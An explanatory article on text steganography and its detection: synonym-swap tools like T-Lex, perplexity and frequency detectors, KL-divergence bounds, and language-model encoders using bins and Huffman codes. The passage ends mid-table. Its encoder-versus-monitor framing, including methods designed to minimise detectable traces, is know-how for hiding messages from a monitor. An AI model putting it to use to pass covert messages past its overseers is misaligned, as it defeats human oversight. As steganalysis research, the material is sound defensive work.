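# Detecting hidden messages in machine-written text: what two decades of steganalysis show

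## What does it mean to hide a message in text, and what must a detector decide?

Text steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking writing so that an observer does not suspect the message exists. Text steganalysis is the task of deciding whether a text carries a hidden message, usually without reading the message itself. Hiding messages is much older than computers. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, retell Herodotus's account of a warning about Xerxes that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet.

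Researchers usually describe the situation with the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything, and he expects them to try to deceive him, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look harmless. The story was based on an arms control problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each side needed to know that the other's equipment could report, for example, the number of missiles without secretly transmitting their location.

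Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, described a way to hide one bit, a single 0 or 1. The sender has two secret encryption keys, and the inspector's public key decrypts the result of either one to the same approved message, so the inspector finds nothing wrong. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, can work out which one the sender used, and that choice conveys the bit. Text steganography relies on the same principle. When a writer can phrase something in two ways, the choice between them can carry a bit.

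In the general version of the problem, the encoder is the person, program or model that puts a message into a text, and the receiver extracts it. The monitor is the party or system that inspects the texts sent between them. A text that carries a hidden message is a stegotext, and one that doesn't is a covertext. The payload is the hidden message, measured in bits, often per word. The encoder and receiver share a key, which is secret data they need to insert and extract the message. Anderson and Petitcolas adopt a rule from cryptography and assume that the monitor knows the whole method and lacks only the key.

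Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists, so a soldier's coded letters to a hostile government can still incriminate him even if no one can read them. Watermarking marks a work to show who owns or made it. Since everyone may know the mark is there, an attacker tries to remove it rather than find it. Encoders often encrypt a message before hiding it. The payload then looks like a series of coin flips, which matters for several of the calculations below.

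### Editing a text and generating one

The older family of methods edits an existing text. Suppose encoder and receiver agree that "begin" stands for 0 and "start" for 1. "The meeting will start at nine" then carries a 1, but a reader who does not know of the agreement sees only a sentence about a meeting. A choice among k interchangeable words carries log₂ k bits, so a choice among four carries two. Monitors have long worried about such hidden messages. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a twentieth-century censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased" and received the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

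True synonyms are rare, however. Bennett (2004), in *Linguistic Steganography*, gives the example of "eat" and "devour". A person can eat or devour lunch, but "ate in the morning" cannot become "devoured in the morning", because "devour" needs an object. A program that swaps the two without checking the sentence leaves an error that a monitor can find. Editing also hides few bits, since only some words in a text have an acceptable alternative. And a monitor who obtains the original can compare the two texts and see every change.

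The newer family of methods generates a new text instead of editing an existing one, and the message determines the wording. Bennett illustrates this with a toy grammar in which each choice has two options, the first standing for 0 and the second for 1. The subject is either a proper name or a common noun, there are two names to choose from, the verb is "is" or "can't be", and the adjective is "asleep" or "crusty". The bits 0110 produce "Trogdor the Burninator can't be asleep". The sentence is grammatical but absurd, and the grammar can produce only sixteen sentences, so a monitor would soon notice the repetition. Neural language models changed the field by giving encoders a better source of choices. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and describes a shift from editing to generation that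 gathered pace in 2019, as encoders began to use these models.

Both families hide the message in choices of language, which are the subject here. Invisible characters, odd spacing and look-alike letters can also carry bits, but a monitor can remove them by normalising the text to standard characters and spacing.

### Next-token probabilities, sampling and perplexity

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to continue with "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". A program usually writes text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating with the model's new probabilities.

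An encoder can use the payload's bits, instead of a random draw, to choose each word. In a simplified example, only three words can follow "beautifully", and the encoder gives each a short code, with the shortest code for the most likely word.

| Next word | Probability in the model | Bits it stands for | Probability after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| clear | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 |
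| green | 0.10 | 11 | 0.25 |

If the next bits of the payload are 11, the encoder writes "green" and moves on to the next word, for which the model produces a new list and the encoder assigns new codes. The receiver runs the same model from the same starting prompt, gets the same list, and decodes "green" as 11. Each word chosen from this list carries one and a half bits on average.

The last column shows how hiding a message changes the word frequencies. The bits of an encrypted payload behave like coin flips, so the next bit is 0 half the time and "blue" appears 50% of the time, compared with 60% under ordinary sampling. "Green" appears two and a half times as often as it normally would. These shifts don't make any single sentence look wrong. Huffman coding, the method used here to assign codes, is early and fairly crude. Later methods distort the probabilities much less or not at all.

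Because a language model gives a probability for each token in light of the tokens before it, the product of these numbers is the probability of the whole text. The product becomes tiny very quickly, and longer texts always have smaller ones. Researchers therefore use perplexity, which corrects for length. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

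If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, explains perplexity as a weighted average branching factor, which here means that the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it had faced four equally likely words. The more predictable the text, the lower its perplexity. Perplexity depends on the model that does the scoring, so the same text can have different perplexities under the encoder's model and the monitor's.

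### The detector's decision

Bennett classifies attacks by what the attacker has, which may include the original text, the hidden message or the encoder's software. The monitor is normally the attacker with the least information. Yan and colleagues assume that the monitor sees a single text, has neither its original nor the key, and must decide whether it contains a hidden message. In this setting, the monitor does not alter the text or need to recover the message.

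Nearly every detector does this in two steps. It first computes a score for the text, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The score may be something as simple as a perplexity or it may come out of a large neural network. The detector then compares the score with a threshold and flags the text if the score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more stegotexts and also flags more innocent texts, so a claim about one kind of error means little without the other. Suppose a researcher tries a detector on 100 stegotexts and 100 covertexts, with this outcome:

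| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stegotexts | 80 | 20 |
| Covertexts | 10 | 90 |

The detection rate is the share of stegotexts that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of covertexts that it flags, here 10%. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly: 80 plus 90 out of 200, or 85%. Many papers also report F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are stegotexts (80 out of 90). F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged stegotexts, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses: 160 / (160 + 10 + 20), or about 0.84. Yan and colleagues note that accuracy and F1 suit test sets with roughly as many stegotexts as covertexts. Real traffic may have a very different base rate, the share of all inspected texts that carry a message.

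All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly picked stegotext scores higher than a randomly picked covertext. For example, if three stegotexts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three covertexts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the stegotext scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it includes performance at thresholds where the false-positive rate would be far too high for any real monitor, so a detector with a good AUROC may still be unusable.

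### How much evidence each word gives

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) analyzes how well the best possible detector could do by treating detection as a standard statistical problem, a choice between two explanations for one observation. The text came either from the cover distribution, which gives the probabilities of innocent texts of a given kind, or from the distribution of stegotexts. If C(x) and S(x) are the probabilities of a text x under the cover and stegotext distributions, a monitor who knew both could calculate the ratio C(x)/S(x) and flag the text whenever it fell below a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other rule catches more stegotexts at the same false-positive rate.

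The logarithm of this ratio is a running total to which each token adds its part. In the Walden Pond example, every "blue" adds log₂(0.60/0.50), or about 0.26 bits, in favour of innocence, and so does every "clear". Every "green" counts 1.32 bits the other way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of these contributions when the text is in fact innocent:

D(C ‖ S) = Σ C(x) · log₂( C(x) / S(x) )

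The sum runs over every possible x, which can be a whole text or, as here, a single next word. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. For the three words in the example it is about 0.10 bits, so one word provides very weak evidence. But a hundred independent choices of the same kind provide about 10.5 bits on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,400 to one. Cachin uses Stein's lemma to make the general point. If the monitor holds the false-positive rate fixed, the smallest achievable share of missed stegotexts shrinks exponentially as independent observations accumulate, at a rate set by the KL divergence. Words in real prose are not independent, so the arithmetic is only a guide, but it explains why a long text or a long correspondence is harder to protect than a short note.

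KL divergence also limits what any detector can do. Cachin shows that processing a text cannot increase the divergence, so the features a detector extracts, whether word counts or the internal values of a neural network, cannot hold more evidence than the text itself. If the divergence for the whole text is D bits, a monitor who must never accuse an innocent writer misses at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the stegotexts. At one bit, that is at least half of them. If an encoder can reach zero divergence, the monitor can only guess.

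Published KL figures can't always be compared directly, because researchers calculate them in different ways that give results on different scales. According to Yan and colleagues, some average the divergence between the model's original and altered probabilities at each step, as in the example above. Others convert whole texts into lists of numbers, assume that these follow a bell curve, and compare the curves for covertexts and stegotexts.

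Cachin raised a more basic difficulty with his own theory. The result depends entirely on which texts count as innocent. If prisoners normally sent each other strings of random bits, an encrypted message would match the cover distribution exactly and the divergence would be zero, but no warden would allow such strings. For natural language, nobody knows the true cover distribution. Most recent work on provably secure methods takes the ordinary output of a language model as its covertext. A monitor whose innocent traffic comes from people compares messages with human writing instead, so a stegotext that matches the model's output perfectly may still stand out.

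## How are synonym swaps and other edits detected?

An encoder that edits an existing text usually starts with something a person wrote, so the monitor can compare the result with ordinary human writing. Most research concerns synonym substitution, such as swapping "begin" for "start". Some swaps put a word where it doesn't fit, and many swaps together make rare words too common. Encoders can reduce both traces, but doing so usually leaves room for fewer hidden bits.

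### How T-Lex hides a message

The encoder and receiver agree on a list of synonym sets and on a numbering of the words in each set, for example in alphabetical order. The encoder's program marks every word in the covertext that appears on the list as a slot. It then converts the payload into a series of numbers and fills each slot with the word from its set that has the corresponding number. Since each replacement comes from the same set as the original word, the receiver can find the same slots in the stegotext and read off the numbers without seeing the covertext.

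Detectors usually target Tyrannosaurus Lex, or T-Lex, a program Keith Winstein wrote in the late 1990s. Anyone can download its encoder, decoder and synonym file from Winstein's page, *Lexical Steganography*. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015) point out in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter* that most other editing programs depend on data that outsiders cannot obtain. Published detection rates therefore describe T-Lex and its variants much better than editing in general.

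T-Lex takes its synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. Many words have several meanings, and a synonym for one meaning may be wrong for another. Taskiran, Topkara and colleagues explain how Winstein dealt with this in *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems*. Suppose one WordNet set contains words A and B, and another contains A, B and C. A and B share both meanings, so a program can swap them anywhere, but C shares only one, so swapping it is unsafe. Rules of this kind left about 30% of WordNet's 70,803 single-word entries usable. The resulting sets had 2.56 words on average, and the largest had 13.

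A choice among three words does not encode a whole number of bits. T-Lex handles this by treating the payload as one large number and writing it with digits that have different ranges, like hours and minutes. Taskiran and colleagues give the example "San Jose is a … little …". The first slot can hold "decent", "fine", "great" or "wonderful", numbered 0 to 3, and the second can hold "metropolis" or "town", numbered 0 and 1. The binary payload 101 is the number 5. Because the second slot has two options, the first digit counts twos, and 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, so the digits are 2 and 1. The encoder therefore writes "San Jose is a great little town".

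Wilson and colleagues estimate that the method can hide about 0.1 bits per sentence, so a 128-bit encryption key would need a text of some 1,300 sentences. The method also makes visible mistakes. When Taskiran and colleagues hid a short message in *Pride and Prejudice*, an invitation "soon afterwards dispatched" became the awkward "soon subsequently dispatched", and "say nothing of the bad" became "say nada of the bad", where "nada" is out of place in Jane Austen's prose.

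### Judging single sentences

In 2006, Taskiran and colleagues used such mistakes to build the first detector for this kind of text. They trained eight trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, on 30,000 sentences of Reuters news. The models differed in vocabulary and in how they handled rare word sequences. A phrase like "say nada of" gets a low probability because it hardly ever occurs. For each sentence, the researchers recorded features such as its total probability, its least and most probable words, and the number of words outside the model's vocabulary. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes from labelled examples, then classified the text using these features.

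They then hid a 781-bit message in another 10,000 Reuters sentences, which changed 1,169 of them. They trained the classifier on 500 changed and 500 unchanged sentences and tested it on the rest. It flagged 84.9% of the changed sentences but correctly passed only 38.6% of the unchanged ones, so the false-positive rate was 61.4%. A survey by Nechta and Fionov (2011), *Applying statistical methods to text steganography*, correctly gives the miss rate as 15.1% but lists 38.6% as the false-positive rate, which makes the detector look much better than it was.

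The test had 669 changed and 8,331 unchanged sentences, so these rates amount to roughly 570 correct flags and 5,100 false alarms. Only about 10% of the flagged sentences had been changed, compared with 7.4% of all sentences in the test, so a flag gave the monitor almost no information.

News is a hard case for this approach. One of the Reuters sentences reads "Manfred Bender scored from a header in the 80th minute". Neither "Manfred" nor "Bender" is in the model's vocabulary, so a sentence with no hidden message shows some of the same warning signs as a bad swap. Taskiran and colleagues expected better results from judging several consecutive sentences together, and later detectors mostly classify whole texts.

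### Does the word fit its context?

A more direct approach compares the word in each slot with the other words that could fill it. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *Detection of synonym-substitution modified articles using context information*, scored how well each synonym suited the words around it. They used Google to check how often the words occur together, and gave more weight to rarer context words. Random swaps tend to replace well-suited words with poorly suited ones, which lowers the text's average score. The classifier used this average and the variance of the scores. The method was slow because a slot with four possible words needed at least four Google searches. Google also does not allow frequent automated queries.

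In *Steganalysis against substitution-based linguistic steganography based on context clusters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2011) estimated the same kind of fit from context clusters, each made up of a synonym and its neighbouring words. Their best reported accuracy was 98.86%.

An encoder can make the same check before it swaps a word. Chang and Clark's system, presented in 2010 and extended in *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution and a Novel Vertex Coding* (2014), looks up a proposed substitute and its neighbouring words in Google's n-gram corpus, a large collection of short word sequences with their frequencies. For instance, WordNet lists "bridge" and "span" as synonyms, but a suspension bridge has a "main span", not a "main bridge", so the check should reject that swap.

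Each substitute that the check rejects reduces how much data the text can hide, so a very strict check produces good sentences but leaves few slots for the message. Chang and Clark measure this trade-off with precision and recall. They use precision, the share of approved substitutes that are acceptable, to represent security, and recall, the share of acceptable substitutes that the check approves, to represent payload.

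Chang and Clark recover some of the lost capacity with a better way of assigning bits. A word with two meanings can belong to two synonym sets and might stand for 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the receiver would not know which to read. T-Lex avoids this problem by discarding most of WordNet. Chang and Clark instead connect synonyms in a network and give each word a single code that differs from its neighbours' codes. Each word then stands for the same bits wherever it appears, and the encoder can keep many more words than T-Lex does.

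Even when "buy" and "purchase" both pass a context check in the same sentence, people prefer one to the other. A code that chooses each word half the time ignores that preference. In *A Survey of Different Methods of Linguistic Transformation for Steganography*, Lin (2014) identifies this as a security problem for codes that give every alternative the same probability, including the one in T-Lex.

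### Counting rare words

Suppose innocent writers choose "buy" over "purchase" 90% of the time. With an encrypted payload, each word fills half the slots in a stegotext. A "purchase" is then five times as likely in a stegotext as in a covertext, which gives the monitor log₂(0.5/0.1) = 2.32 bits of evidence for a hidden message. A "buy" gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits against one. In a stegotext the two occur equally often, so the average per slot is

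0.5 × 2.32 − 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.74 bits

in favour of a hidden message. In a covertext the average is 0.53 bits in the other direction. (The two figures differ because KL divergence depends on which of the two distributions actually produced the text.)

Ten such slots in a stegotext provide 7.4 bits of evidence on average, a likelihood ratio of about 165 to one. Actual texts vary, and the table shows what a monitor can achieve with a simple rule.

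| Slots in the text | Monitor flags the text if it contains | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the rare word | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | the rare word twice | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | at least 4 rare words | 83% | 1.3% |
| 20 | at least 6 rare words | 98% | 1.1% |

With one slot, the monitor can only flag everyone who writes "purchase", which includes a tenth of innocent writers. With two slots, it can cut false alarms to 1%, but then it misses three out of four stegotexts. Twenty slots are enough for almost reliable detection. The calculation assumes that the slots are independent and that the monitor knows the writer's normal preferences. Someone drafting a contract may write "purchase" every time out of habit, so twenty uses of the word would be much weaker evidence than if each had been a separate choice.

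*Linguistic steganalysis using the features derived from synonym frequency* (Xiang, Sun and colleagues, 2012) turned this idea into a detector that doesn't need the rate for each pair of words. It ranks the words in every synonym set by their frequency in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of English. It then pools all sets of the same size and counts how often a text uses the most common word, the second most common, and so on. The features are the gaps between the most common word's share and each rarer word's share, six in all for sets of two, three and four words.

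If the encoder uses a fraction r of the slots, called the embedding rate, and fills them at random, each gap shrinks in a predictable way:

gap in stegotext = (1 − r) × gap in covertext

In innocent text, "buy" accounts for 0.9 of the pair's uses and "purchase" for 0.1, a gap of 0.8. At an embedding rate of 25%, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, and the gap falls to 0.6. At 100%, the gap disappears.

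The researchers collected 5,622 texts that ranged from single chapters to whole books, and hid random messages in them with T-Lex at four embedding rates. They also tested a monitor who lacked T-Lex's synonym list and used a different one, which left out 54% of the words in the original. The results are AUROC values:

| Embedding rate | Monitor has T-Lex's list | Monitor has a different list |
|---|---|---|
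| 100% | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| 75% | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 0.902 |
| 25% | 0.845 | 0.742 |

The drop in the last row fits the example. When "purchase" rises only from 10% to 20%, each slot in a stegotext provides 0.064 bits of evidence on average, less than a tenth of the 0.74 bits at full rate. So if an encoder sends a quarter of the payload, the monitor must examine more than ten times as many slots to reach the same confidence.

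Older detectors did worse on the same material. On a subset of 1,000 shorter texts, the 2008 context method reached an AUROC of 0.943 at full rate and 0.676 at 25%, compared with 0.999 and 0.807 for the frequency features. Xiang and colleagues also tested a method by Luo and colleagues, which relies on the fact that writers tend to stay with one synonym, whereas a payload makes the text switch back and forth. It scored 0.860 at full rate and 0.711 at 25% on the full collection. It needs texts in which words from the same synonym set occur more than once.

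### Codes that disturb frequencies less

Giving common words shorter codes, as in the Walden Pond example, can make the swaps harder to detect. In a set of four synonyms, codes of one, two, three and three bits give the words shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, which is closer to normal usage than 25% each. The average payload falls from 2 bits per slot to 1.75. When Xiang and colleagues built such an encoder, their detector's AUROC at a 25% embedding rate was 0.789, or 0.650 when the detector used the wrong synonym list. The gain is limited because most sets contain only two words, which still get one bit each.

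Matrix coding, a technique from image steganography, reduces the number of swaps. It can hide three bits in seven slots by changing at most one word. Each slot holds a word that stands for 0 or 1, and the slots are numbered in binary from 001 to 111. The receiver takes the numbers of all slots whose words stand for 1 and combines them digit by digit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1 and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the original text decodes to 011 and the message is 110. These differ in the first and last digits, which gives 101, or 5, so the encoder swaps the word in slot 5 and the text then decodes to 110.

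On average this changes one slot in eight and raises the share of "purchase" from 10% to 20%, the same disturbance that T-Lex causes at an embedding rate of 25%. Seven slots carry 3 bits this way, whereas T-Lex at that rate would hide 1.75. The 3 bits are still less than half of the 7 that the slots could hold at full rate.

Other codes leave the frequencies unchanged. Lingyun Xiang, who led the work on the 2012 detector, also worked on two of these. One, from 2017, divides the sequence of synonyms in a text into runs of common words and runs of rare ones. Each run encodes a bit by whether its length is odd or even, and the encoder sets the bits by moving the boundaries between runs. The other, presented in *A word-frequency-preserving steganographic method based on synonym substitution* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), groups the synonyms and hides the payload in the positions of the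 rare words without changing how many there are.

The cost is easy to estimate for the 90/10 example. If ten slots contain one "purchase", the encoder can only choose where to put it, and ten positions carry log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits instead of ten. Over a long text, any code that keeps the 90/10 split can carry at most

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

per slot. Run lengths do worse still. Neighbouring slots differ only 18% of the time when choices are independent, so a hundred slots form about nineteen runs and carry about nineteen bits.

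An encoder that preserves the overall count of each synonym can still move a rare word from a sentence where it fits to one where it may not suit the words around it. This left frequency-preserving codes open to attack. Nechta (2018), in *New method of steganalysis for text data obtained by synonym run-length encoding*, proposed an attack on the 2017 code, which leaves the distribution of synonyms unchanged.

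### Word embeddings and neural networks

Better measures of context helped monitors find these misplaced words. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from a large amount of text so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. *A Word-Embedding-Based Steganalysis Method for Linguistic Steganography via Synonym Substitution* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) compares the embedding of a synonym with those of the words around it. The method weights each comparison by how informative the context word is, ignores words like "the", and adds up the results.

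For example, in Coleridge's line "He holds him with his glittering eye", "glittering" gets a score of 0.228, more than half of it from the nearby "eye". The alternatives "aglitter", "glinting" and "glittery" all score lower. A method that relied on word frequency alone could have wrongly chosen "glittery", which had more Google results than "glittering". The detector uses three features: how often a text contains the best-fitting word from each set of synonyms, how far the chosen words fall short of the best ones, and the average fit.

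The test used 5,000 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The researchers made six sets of stegotexts, four with T-Lex at different rates, one with matrix coding, and one with a code that chooses swaps to minimise damage to the text. F1 was above 90% on all six sets and on average 4.8 points higher than that of the better of two frequency-based detectors. But these texts are long, from a collection that averages about half a megabyte per text, roughly the length of a novel. With equal numbers of stegotexts and covertexts, a detector with an F1 of 90% could still flag one innocent book in ten.

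Wang, Du and Liu (2025), in *Synonym Substitution Steganalysis Based on Heterogeneous Feature Extraction and Hard Sample Mining*, moved to much shorter texts and dropped the synonym list. Their neural network learns from examples which combinations of words are unusual. It examines each sentence, then combines the evidence, with extra weight on sentences that were hard to classify. They chose word pairs as the clue because swaps affect so many of them. When T-Lex used every slot, 33.1% of the word pairs in the altered texts did not occur in the originals, compared with 12.8% at a 25% embedding rate.

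Each test message contained fifty sentences from tweets, film reviews and news. Detection accuracy for T-Lex was 96.5% at a 25% embedding rate and 99.9% at the full rate. For matrix coding, it was 99.2% with three bits in seven slots and 94.3% with four bits in fifteen. The 2019 frequency-preserving code gave almost no protection, with 99.6% accuracy. A network trained only on T-Lex detected that code with 99.7% accuracy, which suggests that the two methods leave similar traces in the sentences even though only T-Lex changes the word counts.

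Accuracy was lower when the training data did not match the test data. A network trained on T-Lex and tested on matrix coding was 81.7% accurate. Accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 91.1% when the kind of text changed between training and testing, and from 76.6% to 87.4% when both the hiding method and the kind of text changed. Shorter texts were also harder to classify. On Twitter text, accuracy was 97.4% for the fifty-sentence messages but 84.5% for original tweets, which have far fewer places to swap in a synonym.

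All three encoders in this study choose from fixed synonym lists, and Wang and colleagues expect more adaptive methods to be harder to detect. One such method uses a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. The encoder blanks out a word, uses the model to find likely replacements, and keeps those above a minimum probability. The payload determines which one goes into the text. The receiver blanks out the same position and gets the same list if the surrounding words have not changed.

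This requirement limits capacity, because the encoder must leave enough of the context unchanged. The minimum probability limits capacity further. Raising the minimum removes unlikely words that might attract attention, but it often leaves only one word, so the slot can't carry any hidden data. A low minimum admits words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, such as "quiet" for "great" in the sentence about San Jose. If the code treats a word with a 60% probability the same as one with 10%, the frequency trace returns.

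Even a code that matched the model's probabilities exactly could be distinguishable from human writing. Yan and colleagues note that editing methods in general have no proof of security.

### Translation and paraphrase

Messages can also be hidden by translating a text from another language, producing several machine translations of each sentence, and encoding bits of the message in the choice among them. Nechta and Fionov give the example of a Russian sentence that can be translated as either "Jack sprayed paint on the wall" or "Jack sprayed the wall with paint". Machine translations often contain odd phrasing, so an awkward sentence is less suspicious in one than it would be in a novel.

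Without the original sentence, the receiver cannot reproduce the list of translations. Chang and Clark mention a hash function as a solution. It uses the secret key to turn any sentence into bits that look random, and the encoder sends a translation whose bits match the message. This method needs many alternatives, because with two translations and one bit to hide, there is a 25% chance that neither is suitable, and with four the chance is still about 6%.

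Detectors for this method have relied on general word statistics. In *Blind linguistic steganalysis against translation based steganography*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2011) divide words into zones by how common they are in the language and examine how a text's words are spread across them. Nechta and Fionov report that stegotexts of this kind contain fewer very common words than natural or ordinarily translated text. They list accuracies of 87.7% for one detector on texts of 20 kilobytes, about 3,400 words, and between 97.65% and 99.69% for another on texts of 10 to 20 kilobytes. These figures are best treated as approximate, given their mistake about the 2006 results.

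Paraphrasing changes whole phrases and offers more choices. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker's CoverTweet applies rules from a database of 169 million paraphrases to a tweet. A language model ranks the results, and a person picks a fluent one that carries the right bits. CoverTweet can hide four bits in a tweet, compared with T-Lex's 0.1 bits per sentence. When Wilson and colleagues attacked their own system, their detector did little better than guessing on single tweets with one hidden bit, but it could identify CoverTweet users by combining evidence from many of their tweets.

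## What traces do text generators leave when they encode a message?

Unlike an editing program, a generator writes the whole text, so every word choice can make it differ from normal writing. Text from the generators of the 1990s differed so much that simple statistics could detect it from a single paragraph. Neural language models write far better, and their text differs mainly in how often likely and unlikely words appear. The size of that difference depends on the coding method that turns the message's bits into tokens.

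### NICETEXT, TEXTO and Markov chains

TEXTO hides data by filling in the blanks in sentence templates. *Re: Mimic Function Stego Programs?* (1996), a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, describes templates such as "The THING VERBs to the PLACE" and a dictionary with 64 words of each type. A choice among 64 words carries six bits, so the three blanks in this template hide 18. The output is about ten times as long as the data, and the mailing-list message doubts that it would ever fool a person.

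In *NiceText*, a conference talk, Chapman (2026) recalls building the more elaborate NICETEXT system with George Davida in 1995, when the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. They wanted to let people send encrypted data that did not look encrypted. If a censor noticed anyway, the sender could claim to enjoy emailing computer-generated love poems, with a random number generator choosing the words.

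*Hiding the Hidden* (Chapman and Davida, 1997) describes a system that encodes bits in its choice of words. In a simple example, the male names "ned" and "tom" stand for 0 and 1, as do the female names "jody" and "tracy". A template that asks for a male, a female and a male name turns the bits 011 into "ned tracy tom". The receiver recovers the bits by looking up each word and ignores the template. The full system had more than 200,000 words in over 6,000 types, and took its templates from sample texts. With Shakespeare as the sample, it produced "I lieu the leopard, and did bake it from him". Chapman and Davida said they cared mostly about how the text looked, not about its statistics.

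Markov chains take statistics into account by choosing each word according to what followed the preceding word or words in a sample text. Peter Wayner had used the same idea with letters in 1992. Bennett explains that Wayner's program looked up which letters could come next and gave the common ones shorter codes, like those for the words in the Walden Pond example. With strings of five letters, the output was mostly real words but made no sense. Wayner's method is Huffman coding run in reverse, and neural encoders later used it the same way.

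### How detectors caught the early generators

TEXTO uses all 64 words of a type about equally often, whereas human writers use a few words constantly and most words rarely. A monitor can learn a lot from this difference by counting words. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this on all three kinds of generator in *A statistical algorithm for linguistic steganography detection based on distribution of words* (2008). Another detector from the same year used correlations between common words and classified 97.19% of texts correctly.

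NICETEXT fails most obviously in word order, which word counts ignore. "Bake", "it", "from" and "him" are all ordinary words, but they hardly ever occur in that sequence. Such sequences raise a text's perplexity. *Linguistic steganography detection based on perplexity* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2008) used this to detect NICETEXT's output, and *Linguistic steganography detection algorithm using statistical language model* (Meng, Hang and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to the other generators.

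| Clue | Generators | Text length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word distribution | All three | 5 kB | 87.4% |
| Word distribution | All three | 10 kB | 95.5% |
| Word distribution | All three | 20 kB | 98.5% |
| Word distribution | All three | 40 kB | 99.6% |
| Language model | All three | 2 kB | 93.9% |
| Language model | All three | 5 kB | 96.3% |
| Perplexity | NICETEXT | One sentence | Over 85% |
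| Perplexity | NICETEXT | Over 400 bytes | Over 99% |

Detectors that used word counts needed several pages of text (five kilobytes, or roughly 850 English words) to be reliable, but those that used perplexity could identify NICETEXT from one paragraph (400 bytes, or about 70 words).

A file compressor can also serve as a detector. Compressors save space by exploiting repeated patterns, so a text shrinks more when it follows another text of the same kind. The monitor appends the suspicious text to a known covertext and to a known stegotext, compresses both files, and checks which one's compressed size increased less. Nechta and Fionov report an accuracy above 99.98% for this attack on TEXTO with texts longer than 400 bytes.

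Text generated by Markov chains was harder to detect, since they copy short word sequences from real writing. Nechta and Fionov report that a detector using word lengths, spaces and letter frequencies was 84.42% accurate on Markov texts of about 500 bytes, and needed 5 kilobytes to reach 99.46%.

### Fixed blocks

Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017), in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, replaced templates with a language model built on an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes text one token at a time. Their encoder splits the vocabulary at random into bins of equal size and numbers the bins in binary. With four bins, each token carries two bits. To hide 100001, the encoder divides it into 10, 00 and 01, then takes from each of those bins in turn the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. The receiver needs only the list of bins, not the model, to recover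 the message.

Suppose four tokens, A, B, C and D, can come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A and B are in bin 0, and C and D are in bin 1. An encrypted payload selects each bin half the time, and the encoder writes the most likely token in that bin, so it writes A and C equally often. C appears more than three times as often as it should, and B and D never appear.

The encoder could instead draw a token at random within the bin, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, show that the divergence is then

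D(C ‖ S) = k − H(B)

where k is the number of bits per token and H(B) is the entropy of the bins, which measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over them. In the example, the bins have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits and a divergence of 0.28. If both bins had a probability of 0.5, the divergence would be zero.

In real text, the probability is often spread very unevenly across the bins. After "once upon a", almost all of it falls on "time", and so in one bin. With eight bins, seven of the eight possible payloads then force the encoder to write something else. Dai and Cai measured the divergence for about 2,000 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most values were low, but a second cluster lay near 3 bits, the maximum for eight bins.

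### Huffman codes

Huffman coding adapts the code to the model's predictions at every step. *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018) combined it with a Markov chain, and *RNN-Stega* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) with a neural network. The encoder takes the most likely tokens, for example the top 128, and repeatedly merges the two least likely entries until one remains. For A to D, it merges D with C (0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2), then adds B (0.5), then A. Each merge adds one bit to the codes of the tokens involved:

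| Token | Model's probability | Code | Probability in stegotext | Evidence of a hidden message (bits) |
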